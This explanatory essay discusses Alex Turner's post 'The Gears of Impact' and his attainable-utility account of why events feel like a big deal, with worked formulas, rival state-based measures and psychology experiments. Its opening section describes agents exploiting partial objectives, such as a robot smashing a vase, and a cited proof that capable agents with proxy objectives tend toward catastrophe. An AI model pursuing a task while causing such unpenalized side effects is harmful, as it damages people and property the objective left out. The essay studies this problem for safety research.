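# Turner's "The Gears of Impact": impact as a change in what an agent expects to attain

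## The problem of side effects and the idea of attainable utility

"The Gears of Impact" is an illustrated blog post by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who was then a doctoral student at Oregon State University. Turner published it on 7 October 2019, according to his website's list of his posts on *impact regularization*, a family of methods for keeping an AI agent's effects on the world small. The post belongs to a longer sequence, *Reframing Impact* (2019), which also appeared on the forum LessWrong under Turner's username, TurnTrout. It deals with a question about ordinary human judgment: why some events feel like a big deal and others don't. Turner's answer is that an event is a big deal to an agent when it changes how well the agent expects to get what it wants. ("Agent" covers anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, so people count, and so do robots.)

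Turner came to this question through a difficulty with the objectives that designers give to AI agents.

### Harm that the objective never mentions

Suppose a designer gives a robot 100 points for crossing a room, minus one point for every second it takes. A vase stands on the shortest path. Driving through the vase takes six seconds and driving around it takes eight, so the robot scores 94 if it smashes the vase and 92 if it doesn't. A robot that is good at maximizing its score will therefore smash the vase. It is working as designed, but the designer left the vase out of the objective. Turner, talking to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), called goals like "Cross the room" and "Make me widgets" partial goals, because they cover the task but not breaking things or interfering with other agents. A side effect is an unwanted change that an agent causes while pursuing its task, so breaking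 eggs to make an omelette doesn't count as one.

Subtracting points for broken vases doesn't protect a lamp or a sleeping cat in the next room. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that rewarding an agent for making a widget may be easy, but each of its actions can have so many effects that penalizing all the bad ones is impractical. Their examples include a robot that breaks equipment and recommender systems that radicalize their users.

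More skill on the agent's part makes this worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write $r^*$ for the designer's true preferences over outcomes and $\hat{r}$ for the proxy, the approximate objective that the agent actually receives. A very capable agent then follows the policy

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{o} \rho^*(o \mid \pi)\, \hat{r}(o),$$

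where a policy $\pi$ is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation, and $\rho^*(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent follows it. Whatever $r^*$ contains and $\hat{r}$ lacks has no influence on the choice. Their illustration is a humanoid robot. With an untrained neural network in control, the robot falls over and lies there, which is useless and also harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward function would do all it could to reach highly rewarded outcomes, and those may look nothing like the world as we know it. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Writing a safe one would take more information than a designer could realistically supply. The result is only as good as its conditions, and the same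 authors grant that most known cases of agents exploiting a flawed objective have been benign.

An impact measure is an attempt to get around the list of harms. The designer keeps the partial goal and adds one general penalty:

$$\text{score} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \text{size of the agent's effect, relative to a baseline}.$$

The baseline is the situation the designer measures change against, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily effects count. In the room with the vase, the robot takes the detour once the penalty for smashing the vase exceeds two points, and the designer never has to mention the vase. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) still describes impact measures as a way to keep agents conservative by penalizing deviation from a baseline.

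Turner had high hopes for impact measures in 2019. In notes to the introduction of *Reframing Impact*, he defends the claim that an impact measure would be the first proposed safeguard that might stop a powerful agent with an imperfect objective from ruining things, without assuming anything about what that objective is. Two years later, on AXRP, he still saw a practical use for impact measures in making robots that don't break things, but he was less excited about letting a very powerful AI pursue a flawed objective at low impact. Even if there were a working knob that set how much impact the AI may have, competing firms would each have a reason to turn it up a little further, and Turner expected that somebody would turn it too far.

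None of this defines the "size of the agent's effect", and the penalty can't work until the designer has a way to say which effects are big. Turner starts from what people mean when they call something a big deal. He rejects the idea that size is the amount of change in the state of the world.

### Five posts on what impact is

The *Reframing Impact* sequence has three parts, each addressing a question from its introduction: why we think some things are big deals, why capable, goal-directed AIs have an incentive to affect us catastrophically, and how we might build agents without that incentive. "The Gears of Impact", published on 7 October 2019, is the last of the five posts that follow the introduction in the first part, "What is impact?". The introduction appeared on 20 September, followed by "Value Impact" (23 September), "Deducing Impact" (24 September), "Attainable Utility Theory: Why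 Things Matter" (27 September) and "World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact" (1 October). The posts on how to penalize an AI agent did not appear until February 2020.

The five posts therefore don't give an algorithm. In the discussion of "World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact", Turner told a reader that "AU theory is descriptive", where AU stands for attainable utility; he had not yet discussed what anybody should implement. Filan doubted in the same discussion that this was the right order of work. He thought that to design a low-impact AI, one should collect situations in which an AI might do something undesirably high-impact and generalize from those, instead of analyzing what an English word means. Turner replied that the choice was mostly a matter of exposition. Intuitions about impact had proved clear-cut and led to the behavior one wants from a low-impact AI, and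 he would have taken a different approach if they had been misleading. This reply depends on other people sharing the intuitions. Turner had tried the material out on friends, and he allowed that some of his conclusions might hold only for people like himself.

### The pebbles and the meteor

The first thought experiment concerns XYZ, a robot from the planet Pebblia. XYZ is a Pebblehoarder, meaning it morally values collections of pebbles. One day all the pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, which Pebblehoarders consider worthless. This is as disastrous for XYZ as Earth shattering would be for a human, at least if XYZ doesn't know that one can make more pebbles. A Pebblehoarder in a faraway colony may or may not care, depending on whether it values the total number of collections or only its own. Humans don't value the pebbles themselves, so they would worry at most about their relations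 with the Pebblehoarders.

Turner then has the reader imagine an asteroid hitting Earth and judge it from four positions: as a human on Earth, as XYZ on Earth, as a human on Pebblia and as XYZ on Pebblia. On Earth it is bad for both, since XYZ has to be alive to hoard pebbles. The human would also feel the loss from Pebblia or anywhere else, while XYZ wouldn't mind if safe at home on Pebblia.

Turner uses the two stories to split impact into two components. Value impact, such as the loss of the pebbles, matters only to agents with particular goals. Objective impact, such as being under the asteroid, matters to agents with almost any goal. Many events have both. For example, someone who gets a promotion may care about the new position itself (value impact) and will also have more cash, which is useful for lots of things (objective impact).

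An "objective" impact is one that matters for nearly every goal, regardless of how much matter moves or whether the event would count as large from no particular point of view. Turner gives the example of a person who finds $100. Almost nothing changes physically, and the find doesn't matter to the rest of the universe, but it matters to whoever is standing there, more or less regardless of what they want. In the pebble example, a whole planet's worth of stone changes its composition, yet the impact is purely value impact. The word "nearly" allows for agents that rank every outcome as equally good, for whom an asteroid is no loss. Turner sets them aside as contrived, since such agents wouldn't do much anyway.

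It is less clear how sharp the line between the two kinds is. One reader mentioned a non-transferable $100 voucher for a video-game shop, which is worth a lot to some agents and nothing to many others. When another reader asked for a general way to tell the two kinds apart, Turner declined to draw an exact line. He expected any natural event to affect either a very high or a very low percentage of possible agents, so the answer would usually be obvious. The voucher seems to be a fairly natural event that falls in between, but it probably doesn't hurt the theory much, because Turner goes on to explain both kinds of impact in the same way.

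### Attainable utility

Before explaining impact, Turner notes in "Deducing Impact" that a traffic jam is bad for a late commuter but matters little to anyone else, so impact is relative to the agent and its situation. He also has the reader imagine growing up believing that the sun is about to go supernova. Discovering that it won't explode would be enormous news to such a person, but it has zero impact on us because we expected it all along. Impact must therefore be a comparison. Turner then gives the reader fifteen minutes to find one everyday sentence that covers all the examples.

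Turner thinks we ask ourselves of any event, "How does this change my ability to get what I want?" The impact is the change in that ability. Rohin Shah, who summarized these posts for the Alignment Newsletter, gave the examples of a new church and money. A new church has more impact on a Christian than on a non-Christian because it changes how well people with certain goals can do. Money has impact on almost any agent that knows what money is. An agent's attainable utility for a given goal is how well it can achieve that goal from its present situation.

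One reader remarked that this is close to a tautology, and Turner agreed that it is one. He thought it worth stating because almost nobody writing about impact had started from the idea that an AI should leave us able to get what we want. But the admission limits what the examples can prove. For example, when a taxi driver who is indifferent between destinations hears where the passenger is going, the driver's plans for the next half hour change completely but the driver's prospects stay the same. A reader thought that this change of plans was exactly what "impact" means, while Turner answered that it just feels like learning something. Neither is wrong about the taxi driver, because the reader uses "impact" for a change in plans and Turner uses it for a change in prospects.

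To say more precisely what "ability to get" might mean takes some vocabulary from decision theory. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, given some goal. Expected utility is the average of those numbers over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If $u(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$, then an agent in state $s$ that follows policy $\pi$ has the expected utility

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid s, \pi)\, u(o).$$

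The optimal value of a state $s$ is what the agent would get by acting as well as possible from then on, $V^{*}(s) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s)$. The on-policy value is $V^{\pi}(s)$ for the policy the agent will actually follow, even if that policy is suboptimal. It can equal the optimal value but never exceed it.

A student can apply for a $1,000 grant by filling in a tedious form before Friday. If she applies, she has an 80% chance of getting it; otherwise she gets nothing. The best policy is to apply, so if utility is measured in dollars, the optimal value of her situation is 0.8 × 1,000 = 800. But she puts off forms, and anyone who knows her would give a 25% chance that she sends this one in, so her on-policy value is 0.25 × 800 = 200. On Wednesday the foundation cancels the grant. Her optimal value drops by 800 and her on-policy value by 200, and "her ability to get what she wants" could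 refer to either. If she had never heard of the grant, she may not have lost anything she would notice.

Shah ran into the same ambiguity. He had once described Turner's measure to Turner as the optimal Q-function for the optimal utility function. (A Q-function gives, for each state and action, how well an agent can achieve its goal if it takes that action there.) In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah called this description a bit inaccurate, since the function should be relative to what we expect and know. Another reader asked Turner how attainable utility differs from expected utility, given that the two should be nearly the same for anyone who expects to maximize. Turner called this a great catch and put off the answer for two posts. "The Gears of Impact" then addresses what "ability to get" means for an agent that doesn't know everything about its situation and won't always choose its best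 option.

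## Turner's account: impact depends on beliefs and predicted actions

According to Turner, an agent judges its ability to get what it wants using its beliefs about the world and its predictions of its own actions, and it can be wrong about both. In the discussion of *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner says an event feels like a big deal when it makes us think our goals are more or less achievable than we had thought. He gives the example of a maze in which the reader's only goal is to reach a gray tile, and then the tile becomes unreachable. Turner thinks this feels like a huge setback, but only to someone who understands the rules well enough to realize what happened. One reader objected that a person with no idea how the maze works never expected to reach the tile and so loses nothing. Turner called the criticism fair, because he had forgotten to say that the tile starts out reachable.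 But the objection supports his account, because it shows that the same change to the maze can be a disaster for one person and nothing to another who differs only in what they expected beforehand.

### A formula for felt impact

One reader answered the exercise in Turner's "Deducing Impact" with a formula. Take the expected utility an agent would have if it were certain of an event $E$, subtract the expected utility it has now, and ignore the sign. If we keep the sign, so that good news comes out positive and bad news negative, the felt impact of learning $E$ is

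$$\text{felt impact}(E) = \sum_o P(o \mid E)\,u(o) \;-\; \sum_o P(o)\,u(o).$$

The utilities $u(o)$ are the same in both sums, so the agent's goal stays fixed and only its probabilities move.

Another reader wanted to divide the difference by the original expectation, which gives a percentage. A third reader objected with an example. Suppose an agent's utility falls from 100 to 1 and later from 1 to 0. The first drop is 99% and the second is 100%, so the second counts as the larger impact, although the agent would surely give up more to prevent the first. Percentages also require a true zero, which utilities don't have. Adding 100 to every outcome's utility changes no decision but changes every percentage. It doesn't change the plain difference. That difference still depends on the scale, however, so a felt impact of 50 for one person and 20 for another can't be compared without a further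 argument that their units match.

The formula alone implies that the same job offer can have a different impact depending on how likely the applicant thought it was. Suppose the job is worth 100 to her and no job is worth 0. If she thinks an offer is 50% likely, her expected utility is 50, so an offer has a felt impact of +50 and a rejection −50. If she thinks an offer on the same terms is 99% likely, it has a felt impact of only +1 and a rejection −99.

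Now suppose she is calibrated, meaning that the things she considers 99% likely happen 99% of the time. Her average felt impact in the second case is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0, and it is also zero in the first. This holds in general. If exactly one of the events $E_1, E_2, \dots$ will happen, then

$$\sum_i P(E_i)\,\text{felt impact}(E_i) = 0,$$

because the average of her possible later estimates is her present estimate. If she expected the news to be good on balance, she would already have raised her estimate. She can still expect a shock. With the signs removed, as in the reader's version, the average is 50 for the uncertain job and 1.98 for the nearly certain one.

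On this account, a pessimist has a higher average felt impact than a realist. An applicant who always thinks her chances are 50% when they are 90% has an average felt impact of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = +40 per application, though she gets no more jobs than someone who knows the odds.

The formula also doesn't depend on whether beliefs are true. Suppose her savings are worth 80 to her and the bank calls to tell her, by mistake, that they're gone. If she believes it, the felt impact is −80, as for a real theft, and she gets +80 when the bank calls back to apologize. If a thief really does empty the account and she doesn't notice, the felt impact is zero until she next checks the balance. This seems to describe how she feels correctly, but it gets the time of the harm wrong, since the thief made her worse off on the day of the theft. A discussion under TurnTrout's post on world states gives two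 awkward examples. A false belief in happy ghosts raises the attainable utility of someone who cares about ghosts, by that person's own estimate, and distracting people from bad news keeps their estimates from falling.

### What the agent will do, not what it could do

The probabilities in the formula also cover the agent's own future actions. Turner gives the example of a sad person who still feels that they "could" do a ton of work, because nothing makes it physically impossible. If the sadness suddenly lifts, the person could do the same work as before. Cheering up would therefore have no impact if attainable utility only compared what people could do, but it plainly feels like a big deal. Turner concludes that we must be counting what we predict we'll do, which one reader calls the "no coulds" rule.

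The post puts numbers on the sad person's evening. There is a 90% chance that he mopes and watches Netflix, with an expected utility of 1. There is a 6% chance that he texts his ex (−500) and a 4% chance that he works (10). His predicted value is therefore

$$0.90 \times 1 + 0.06 \times (-500) + 0.04 \times 10 = -28.7,$$

while his best option is worth 10. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, these are the on-policy value and the optimal value of his situation.

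A reader asked whether it would be a big deal if one of these options suddenly disappeared. The answer depends on what he would do instead. The simplest assumption is that the remaining options keep their relative probabilities, so without texting, the odds of Netflix versus work are 90 to 4.

| What becomes impossible | Predicted value | Change | Best option | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −28.7 | – | 10 | – |
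| Texting the ex | 1.4 | +30.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Working | −30.3 | −1.6 | 1 | −9 |
| Watching Netflix | −296 | −267.3 | 10 | 0 |

If his phone dies and he can't text, his prospects improve greatly by his own prediction but don't change by the standard that considers only his best option. Losing the chance to work is a loss of 9 by the best-option standard but only 1.6 by prediction, since he was unlikely to work anyway. Most of the 1.6 comes from the chance of texting rising from 6% to 6.25%, which accounts for 1.25, rather than from the lost work.

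The Netflix row looks absurd because of the assumption. Few people become 60% likely to text an ex because a streaming service is down. If the whole 90% shifted to work instead, his predicted value would rise from −28.7 to −20.6, and the outage would be mildly good news. So the size of the impact, and even whether it is good or bad, depends on how he expects to behave in the new situation as well as on the options and their probabilities.

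Another of Turner's examples supports the rule more convincingly than the arithmetic does. In the discussion of *Attainable Utility Theory*, he imagines losing his capacity for "wanting", in the neuroscientific sense of whatever motivates a person to act. He compares this to losing significant executive function, roughly the ability to plan and follow through. He could still find value in life and good things might still happen to him, but his own actions would be less likely to bring them about. All his options would remain open, and the loss would come entirely from what he predicts he would do with them.

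The rule is harder to apply to options that people like to have but may not use. The reader with the question about the sad person wondered whether money breaks the rule, because much of its value lies in what one could buy. Under the formula, money counts to the extent that its owner expects to spend it well. The same reader imagined being equally likely to host a meetup or go on a long bike ride, until a pandemic rules out one of them. If the meetup is worth 10 and the ride 8, the predicted value is 9, and losing the ride raises it to 10. This is odd because people usually dislike losing options, even second-best ones. Turner replied that being confined in a pandemic has objective impact and perhaps some value impact too, such as not being able to see one's family. This is plausible because a lockdown removes much more than one bike ride, and nearly everyone expected to do some of the things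 it removes.

The rule also has a gap for goals that the agent doesn't have. If we only count what a person with no interest in seeing the color red will do, their attainable utility for seeing red is whatever red they happen to come across. But Turner wants to say that they are able to see lots of red and just won't. When a reader distinguished two meanings of "able", Turner chose the one in which an agent is able to achieve something to the extent that it would achieve it if that were its goal. For a goal the agent already has, this is the same as predicting its actual behavior.

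### Attention and the impact that vanishes

Nobody compares every possible plan. In a recap later in the sequence, Turner describes people as working through possibilities, discarding one after another, until they have found the best plan they can. This sounds like it contradicts the sad person's weighted average. One way to fit the two together is to suppose that people pick the best of the plans that come to mind, and value each plan by how they expect it to go with themselves in charge of it. If $A$ is the set of plans an agent is currently considering, its estimate is then

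$$V_A = \max_{p \in A} \mathbb{E}[u \mid p].$$

This explains a kind of impact that comes and goes within a minute. Suppose you walk to a Thai restaurant for a dinner worth 20 to you and find the restaurant closed. The only alternative you can think of is to go home and eat toast, which is worth 5, so you feel a loss of 15. Then you remember the Vietnamese place around the corner, which is worth 19. Turner argues that once you consider the new plan, you notice that it isn't much worse than the old one, and the impact vanishes, though in this example a loss of 1 remains.

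The second change, from 5 to 19, happened without any news. The Vietnamese place was open all along, and somebody who had thought of it at once would have felt only the loss of 1. So felt impact can come from thinking as well as from learning about the world. The result that felt impact averages out to zero doesn't cover this case, because it assumes an agent that has already taken everything it knows into account. A person who tends to forget the alternatives can repeatedly predict that they will feel a sharp loss and then recover. When no other plan is nearly as good, as when a house burns down, the loss remains even after the person has searched for alternatives.

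### Temporal-difference error

In the notes to "The Gears of Impact", Turner says that felt impact corresponds to temporal-difference error, a quantity from reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards). The lecture slides *Temporal Difference learning*, from the Professur für Künstliche Intelligenz, give it as

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

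Here $V(s_t)$ is the agent's estimate of future reward from its current state, $r_{t+1}$ is the reward it gets on the next step, and $V(s_{t+1})$ is its estimate once it reaches the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the error for the applicant who thought her chances were 50% is the same as her felt impact. On the day the offer arrives she hasn't earned anything yet, so $r_{t+1} = 0$, and her estimate goes from 50 to 100, which gives an error of +50. The reward term matters when the reward itself arrives. Someone looking forward to a dinner worth 10 has an estimate of 10 before it and 0 after it. The error is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, so an evening that goes exactly as expected has no felt impact, however pleasant it was. Without the reward term, it would register as a loss of 10. The earlier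 formula didn't need this term because its utilities cover the whole outcome, including the part that is already past.

A learning agent uses the error to correct its estimate. The slides give the rule $V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$, where $\alpha$ sets how far each surprise moves the estimate. If the pessimistic applicant learned this way with $\alpha = 0.1$, her first offer would move her estimate from 50 to 55. After many applications, her estimate would hover around 90 and her good and bad surprises would roughly cancel out. Under this rule, a lasting run of good surprises is a sign that the agent isn't learning.

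The comparison doesn't by itself rule out "coulds". Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, computes its error from the value of the best action available in the next state, even if the agent won't take that action. When the sad person's phone dies, an error based on his best option is 10 − 10 = 0, while one based on his predicted behavior is about +30. In his notes, however, Turner describes attainable utility as something like an on-policy prediction, and says that counting "coulds" would bring it closer to the optimal value function.

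### Predicting one's own actions

In a textbook reinforcement learning problem, the policy is a rule that anyone can write down and evaluate from outside, but a person has no such rule to consult. In his notes, Turner says the theory relies on our having reasonable beliefs about what we'll do and how events will affect our later decisions. Nobody knows how to formalize that kind of reasoning, so he leaves it as a black box.

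The difficulty is that the agent is *embedded*, meaning that it is part of the world it is predicting. Suppose the sad person works out that his evening is worth −28.7, gets scared and blocks his ex's number. His estimate was reasonable when he made it, but his reaction to it made it false. We could ask for a prediction that remains true after he has taken it into account, but there may be several. If he expects to work, that expectation may lead him to start working, while if he expects to mope, he may see no point in starting. Either prediction comes true if he makes it, and the two give his evening very different values.

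This black box is a limited problem for a theory of how people feel, because people do form expectations about themselves, and we can ask them what they expect and compare the answer with how they react. But we can't use the theory to predict what someone will expect. The black box is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to compute attainable utility. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent isn't embedded and the "no coulds" rule no longer applies, Turner's notes identify attainable utility with the optimal value.

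### Why many goals share useful subgoals

The post ends with an exercise on *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to share useful subgoals such as staying alive or getting money. Turner asks why it happens and whether a reality without it can be coherently imagined. One reader answered that some subgoals raise attainable utility for a broad class of goals, and that without such subgoals, no two goals could share any steps. The reader thought this possible in toy universes but very hard to imagine in the real one.

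Turner's later explanation attributes the two kinds of impact to the routes by which agents reach their goals. Fast travel to most places on Earth goes through an airport, so people with many different destinations can use the same one. Similarly, suppose a robot starts in a lobby and its goal is to reach one of four rooms. A door on the left leads to room A, and a corridor on the right leads to rooms B, C and D. If the corridor collapses, three of the four possible goals become unreachable. If the left door jams, only a robot that wants room A loses anything. Because the floor plan makes more goals depend on the corridor than on the door, the collapse is close to an objective impact, while the jammed door is a value impact.

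If we remove the corridor and give each room its own door to the lobby, no door helps with more than one goal. This resembles the toy universe the reader had in mind, but if the robot can break down in the lobby, staying in working order still helps it reach all four rooms. To remove that shared subgoal too, we'd have to imagine a robot that nothing can damage.

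## Rival accounts of impact and the evidence between them

The most natural rival to Turner's account is that an event is a big deal when it changes the world a lot. Turner once held a similar view, that impact is closely related to changes in what objects are, as when a vase turns into a red vase. In his post on world states, he spent three minutes looking for cases that this rule gets wrong. They include losing your keys, flunking a critical test and having your heart broken, where hardly any object changes. He also admitted that nobody had offered such a theory to explain human intuitions. Researchers had proposed state-based measures as penalties for AI agents, where the idea is most developed.

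### Change in the state of the world

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with a simple penalty that charges an agent for making it hard to get back to a baseline state. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and the discount factor $\gamma_r$ makes slow routes count for less. If $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is just the best available probability of ever getting to $y$. The simple penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline. It hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more for free.

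Relative reachability fixes this by looking at every state instead of only the baseline. If $s_t$ is the current state and $s'_t$ the baseline, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set $S$ of all states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Krakovna and colleagues tested both penalties in small grid worlds. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer path pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it back. Strictly speaking, even the push to the side is irreversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simple penalty is therefore at its maximum for both pushes, and the agent pushes the box into the corner. Relative reachability penalizes the corner push more, because it makes every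 state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so the agent takes the longer path.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to tell the agent what the box is for. A commenter on Turner's post, riceissa, made the same point more generally, saying that a change of state seems easier to calculate than an effect on what humans want, which takes detailed knowledge of human values.

But relative reachability gives strange results as an account of what feels like a big deal. Turner gives the example of something jumbling stars that are forever out of our reach, which is a huge change in the state of the world but doesn't matter to us. We can score such a change in a world with eight states: a robot is on the left or the right of a room, a vase is intact or broken, and the unreachable stars are in arrangement A or B. With an intact vase and arrangement A, the robot can reach all four states that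 contain A. Smashing the vase makes two of them unreachable, so without discounting the score is 2/8 = 0.25. If the stars switch to B instead, all four become unreachable and the score is 4/8 = 0.5, twice the score for smashing the vase.

This does no harm in a penalty, because a robot that can't affect the stars is never penalized for them. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest giving each state its own weight, since people value access to some states much more than others. But weights alone don't solve the problem, because every state includes some arrangement of the stars. We would also have to merge the states that differ only in their stars. That leaves four states, with a score of 0 for the stars and 2/4 = 0.5 for the vase, which is the right order. But we can merge them only if we already know that nobody cares about the stars. Turner makes much the same reply when he says that an ability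 to reach world states, weighted by how much we care, is just attainable utility "with extra steps".

Ricardo Meneghin, another commenter, thought the merging would happen on its own, because a useful agent doesn't keep track of the air molecules it displaces. Its picture of the world should therefore already match our sense of what matters, and change in that picture would be a good measure of impact. This probably works in many ordinary cases, but it doesn't work for Turner's pebbles. A human and a Pebblehoarder could have exactly the same picture of pebbles turning into obsidian, even though the change is a disaster only for the Pebblehoarder.

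Turner's other argument concerns *ontology*, a person's inventory of what the world consists of. If our sense of impact came directly from the details of the world's state, and so depended on our ontology, then people who were confused about what things consist of should also be confused about what is a big deal. Turner asks the reader to imagine not knowing what anything is made of and then receiving a $20,000 bonus, and predicts that the bonus would feel the same as ever. Someone who reads a physics book and concludes that love can't exist because there are only particles is having an *ontological crisis*. If our sense of impact didn't depend on our ontology, such a crisis should not affect it. But Turner had gone through one two years earlier and remembered being unsure what was a big deal until it was over. His explanation is that in a crisis we don't know whether there is any utility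 to attain.

The bonus is weak evidence. Somebody who has never heard of atoms still knows what money is, so the example rules out a theory about particles but not one about everyday things like bank balances. The crisis is better evidence, but it is one person's memory of a confusing time.

Kaj Sotala had arrived at a similar model of how people deal with such crises but interpreted them differently. Sotala thought we form concepts as tools for getting what we value. Money fifty steps to the left and money fifty steps to the right are both "within reach", while money on the moon and money at Alpha Centauri are both "unreachable", so moving money within either category has little impact. This fits the example of the stars well. But Sotala suspected that our core values are feelings, such as feeling loved or safe, and that most crises don't touch them. Turner didn't see how people could rebuild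 their ontology to serve their values while those values seemed undefined. If Sotala is right, a person in crisis can still attain plenty of utility but has lost track of what would provide it. That would also make impact hard to judge, so the crisis supports the attainable utility account under either interpretation.

John Wentworth's comment also counts against the world-state view. An agent's utility depends on variables in its model of the world, and these don't have to correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is a false belief in happy ghosts, where no measure of the actual world will detect a change in how the ghosts are doing. The example is also a problem for Turner's account, because we can say what the believer expects, but it isn't clear what the believer's true attainable utility would be. Turner agreed that the formalisms weren't yet good enough to give to an AI as an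 objective.

Turner's argument against defining impact as change in the world state succeeds as a claim about what feels impactful to people, mainly because of the stars and pebbles examples. It doesn't show that state-based penalties work badly. When Krakovna and colleagues tested an attainable-utility penalty in the box gridworld, it did about as well as relative reachability, which is a state-based penalty.

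### Changes of plan

The example of the indifferent taxi driver comes from a commenter called Slider, who saw impact as a change of plans. Slider thought that news could be bad without being impactful, and impactful without being good or bad. People who say "This is my life now" may mean that everything is different, but not that it is better or worse.

This point has some merit. Suppose a couple can't decide between jobs in two cities that they consider equally good, so they toss a coin. On Turner's account, the result has no felt impact, but most couples would probably call it a big deal. Turner could answer that the result helps some of their goals and hurts others, say by putting them nearer to family and further from the sea. But then they aren't responding to the overall change in attainable utility, which is zero.

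The exploding sun is a harder case for Slider's view. Slider imagined being helpless, so that life would go on as usual until the end, and didn't find the scenario impactful. Turner was baffled that learning your family won't die within a week might not feel like a big deal. Most people would surely side with Turner, even if the news didn't change their plans for the week.

The amount of information someone receives doesn't measure impact either. A driver who considers 1,024 addresses equally likely gets 10 bits of information from hearing the right one. A patient with a 50% chance of having a fatal disease gets 1 bit from the test result.

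### The planet that cancels out

Another commenter on *Attainable Utility Theory* accepted that the feeling of impact usually follows our ability to achieve what we value, but thought this ability was only a proxy. The commenter described a planet of aliens, some joyful and some suffering, in such proportions that by your own morality its existence is exactly neutral. The planet existed long ago, and you could never have affected it. You now learn that something vaporized it. The news changes neither your expected utility nor your best course of action, but the commenter still considered the planet's destruction a big deal.

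Turner answered that under those assumptions it didn't feel at all impactful to him, and that it felt like learning a new fact, as with the taxi driver. His report is good evidence of a feeling, at least in Turner, that these cases don't trigger, but it can't show that the commenter was wrong to report a different reaction. The 20 or so people who saw an early version mostly shared Turner's intuitions, but a theory of how people feel needs more evidence than that. Turner also specifies the feeling by giving examples of it, so he can always classify a counterexample as some other feeling. He acknowledged that readers looking for edge cases would probably find some, and that he'd have trouble clarifying what he meant without access to their emotions.

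The proxy view may conflict with Turner's account less than it seems to. Nobody has practice in feeling exactly neutral about a planet, so a quick emotional judgment could easily treat "everyone died" as bad before a careful calculation gives zero. If felt impact is the change in that quick estimate, the planet is not a counterexample to his account. But we can then no longer work out someone's felt impact from the values they would state on reflection.

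### The tautology and the 95%

Turner admitted that his claim is a tautology but defended it as a way to redirect research. He thought that people who ask what big deals have in common soon start thinking about vases and how much has changed, and that this habit was so strong that his alternative didn't make sense to them at first. As an example, he cited the opening of a blog post on relative reachability, which focuses on disruption of the agent's environment. That focus fairly describes the work by Krakovna and colleagues, which mentions near the end, as a direction for later research, that people value some states more than others.

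A tautology can be useful in this way, but it needs no evidence. When Turner finished the sequence in 2020, however, he gave 95% credence to the statement that attainable utility theory describes how people feel impacted, the highest figure on his list. The remaining 5% makes sense only if the theory could be false, which it could be once "what we want" is defined as a utility and impact as the change in an agent's estimate of it. Larger changes in the estimate should then feel like larger impacts, and news that doesn't change the estimate should feel like little impact.

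### Experiments on expectation and emotion

Psychologists have measured how people feel about outcomes that they did or didn't expect. The experiments below did not test Turner's claim, and they measured pleasure or happiness rather than how big a deal something is. A scale from unhappy to happy can't capture an event like the taxi driver's, which might be a big deal without being good or bad, so these experiments can't settle the dispute with Slider.

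In *Choice and the Relative Pleasure of Consequences*, Mellers (2000) reviews studies in which people chose between two gambles on a screen. A spinner then picked an outcome, and they rated how they would feel about it or, when the money was real, how they did feel. A loss of $8 was very painful when the alternatives were wins of $32, but slightly pleasant when the alternatives were losses of $32. If we assume even odds and treat dollars as utility, a person in the first case expected +12 and ended 20 below that, while a person in the second expected −20 and ended 12 above. So the change in expectation has the same sign as the feeling in both cases, although both people lost $8.

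Mellers and her collaborators summarize such results in a formula. If a gamble has outcomes $A$ and $B$, the pleasure of getting $A$ is

$$R_A = J\big[u_A + d(u_A - u_B)\,(1 - s_A)\big],$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the utilities, $s_A$ is how likely the person thought $A$ was, $d$ is a function for disappointment or elation, and $J$ turns the result into a rating. If $d$ leaves the difference as it is, the second term equals

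$$(1 - s_A)(u_A - u_B) = u_A - \big[s_A u_A + (1 - s_A)u_B\big],$$

which is the felt impact from Turner's account: the utility she got minus the utility she expected. The term $u_A$ is extra. It allows a prize to be pleasant even when its winner was certain of it.

In the data, disappointment weighs more than elation, so $d$ is not the identity function. If disappointment weighed twice as much, the job applicant with even odds would average 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25 instead of zero, even with perfectly calibrated beliefs.

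The same pattern appears outside the gambles. Students who expected a lower grade anticipated more pleasure from any given grade. In a spelling test, participants overestimated how often they were right, and failure felt worse when it surprised them. These results favor explaining impact as a change in expectation, but they can't rule out a comparison with what might have been, because with only two outcomes, the shortfall from the expectation is the shortfall from the other outcome multiplied by $1 - s_A$.

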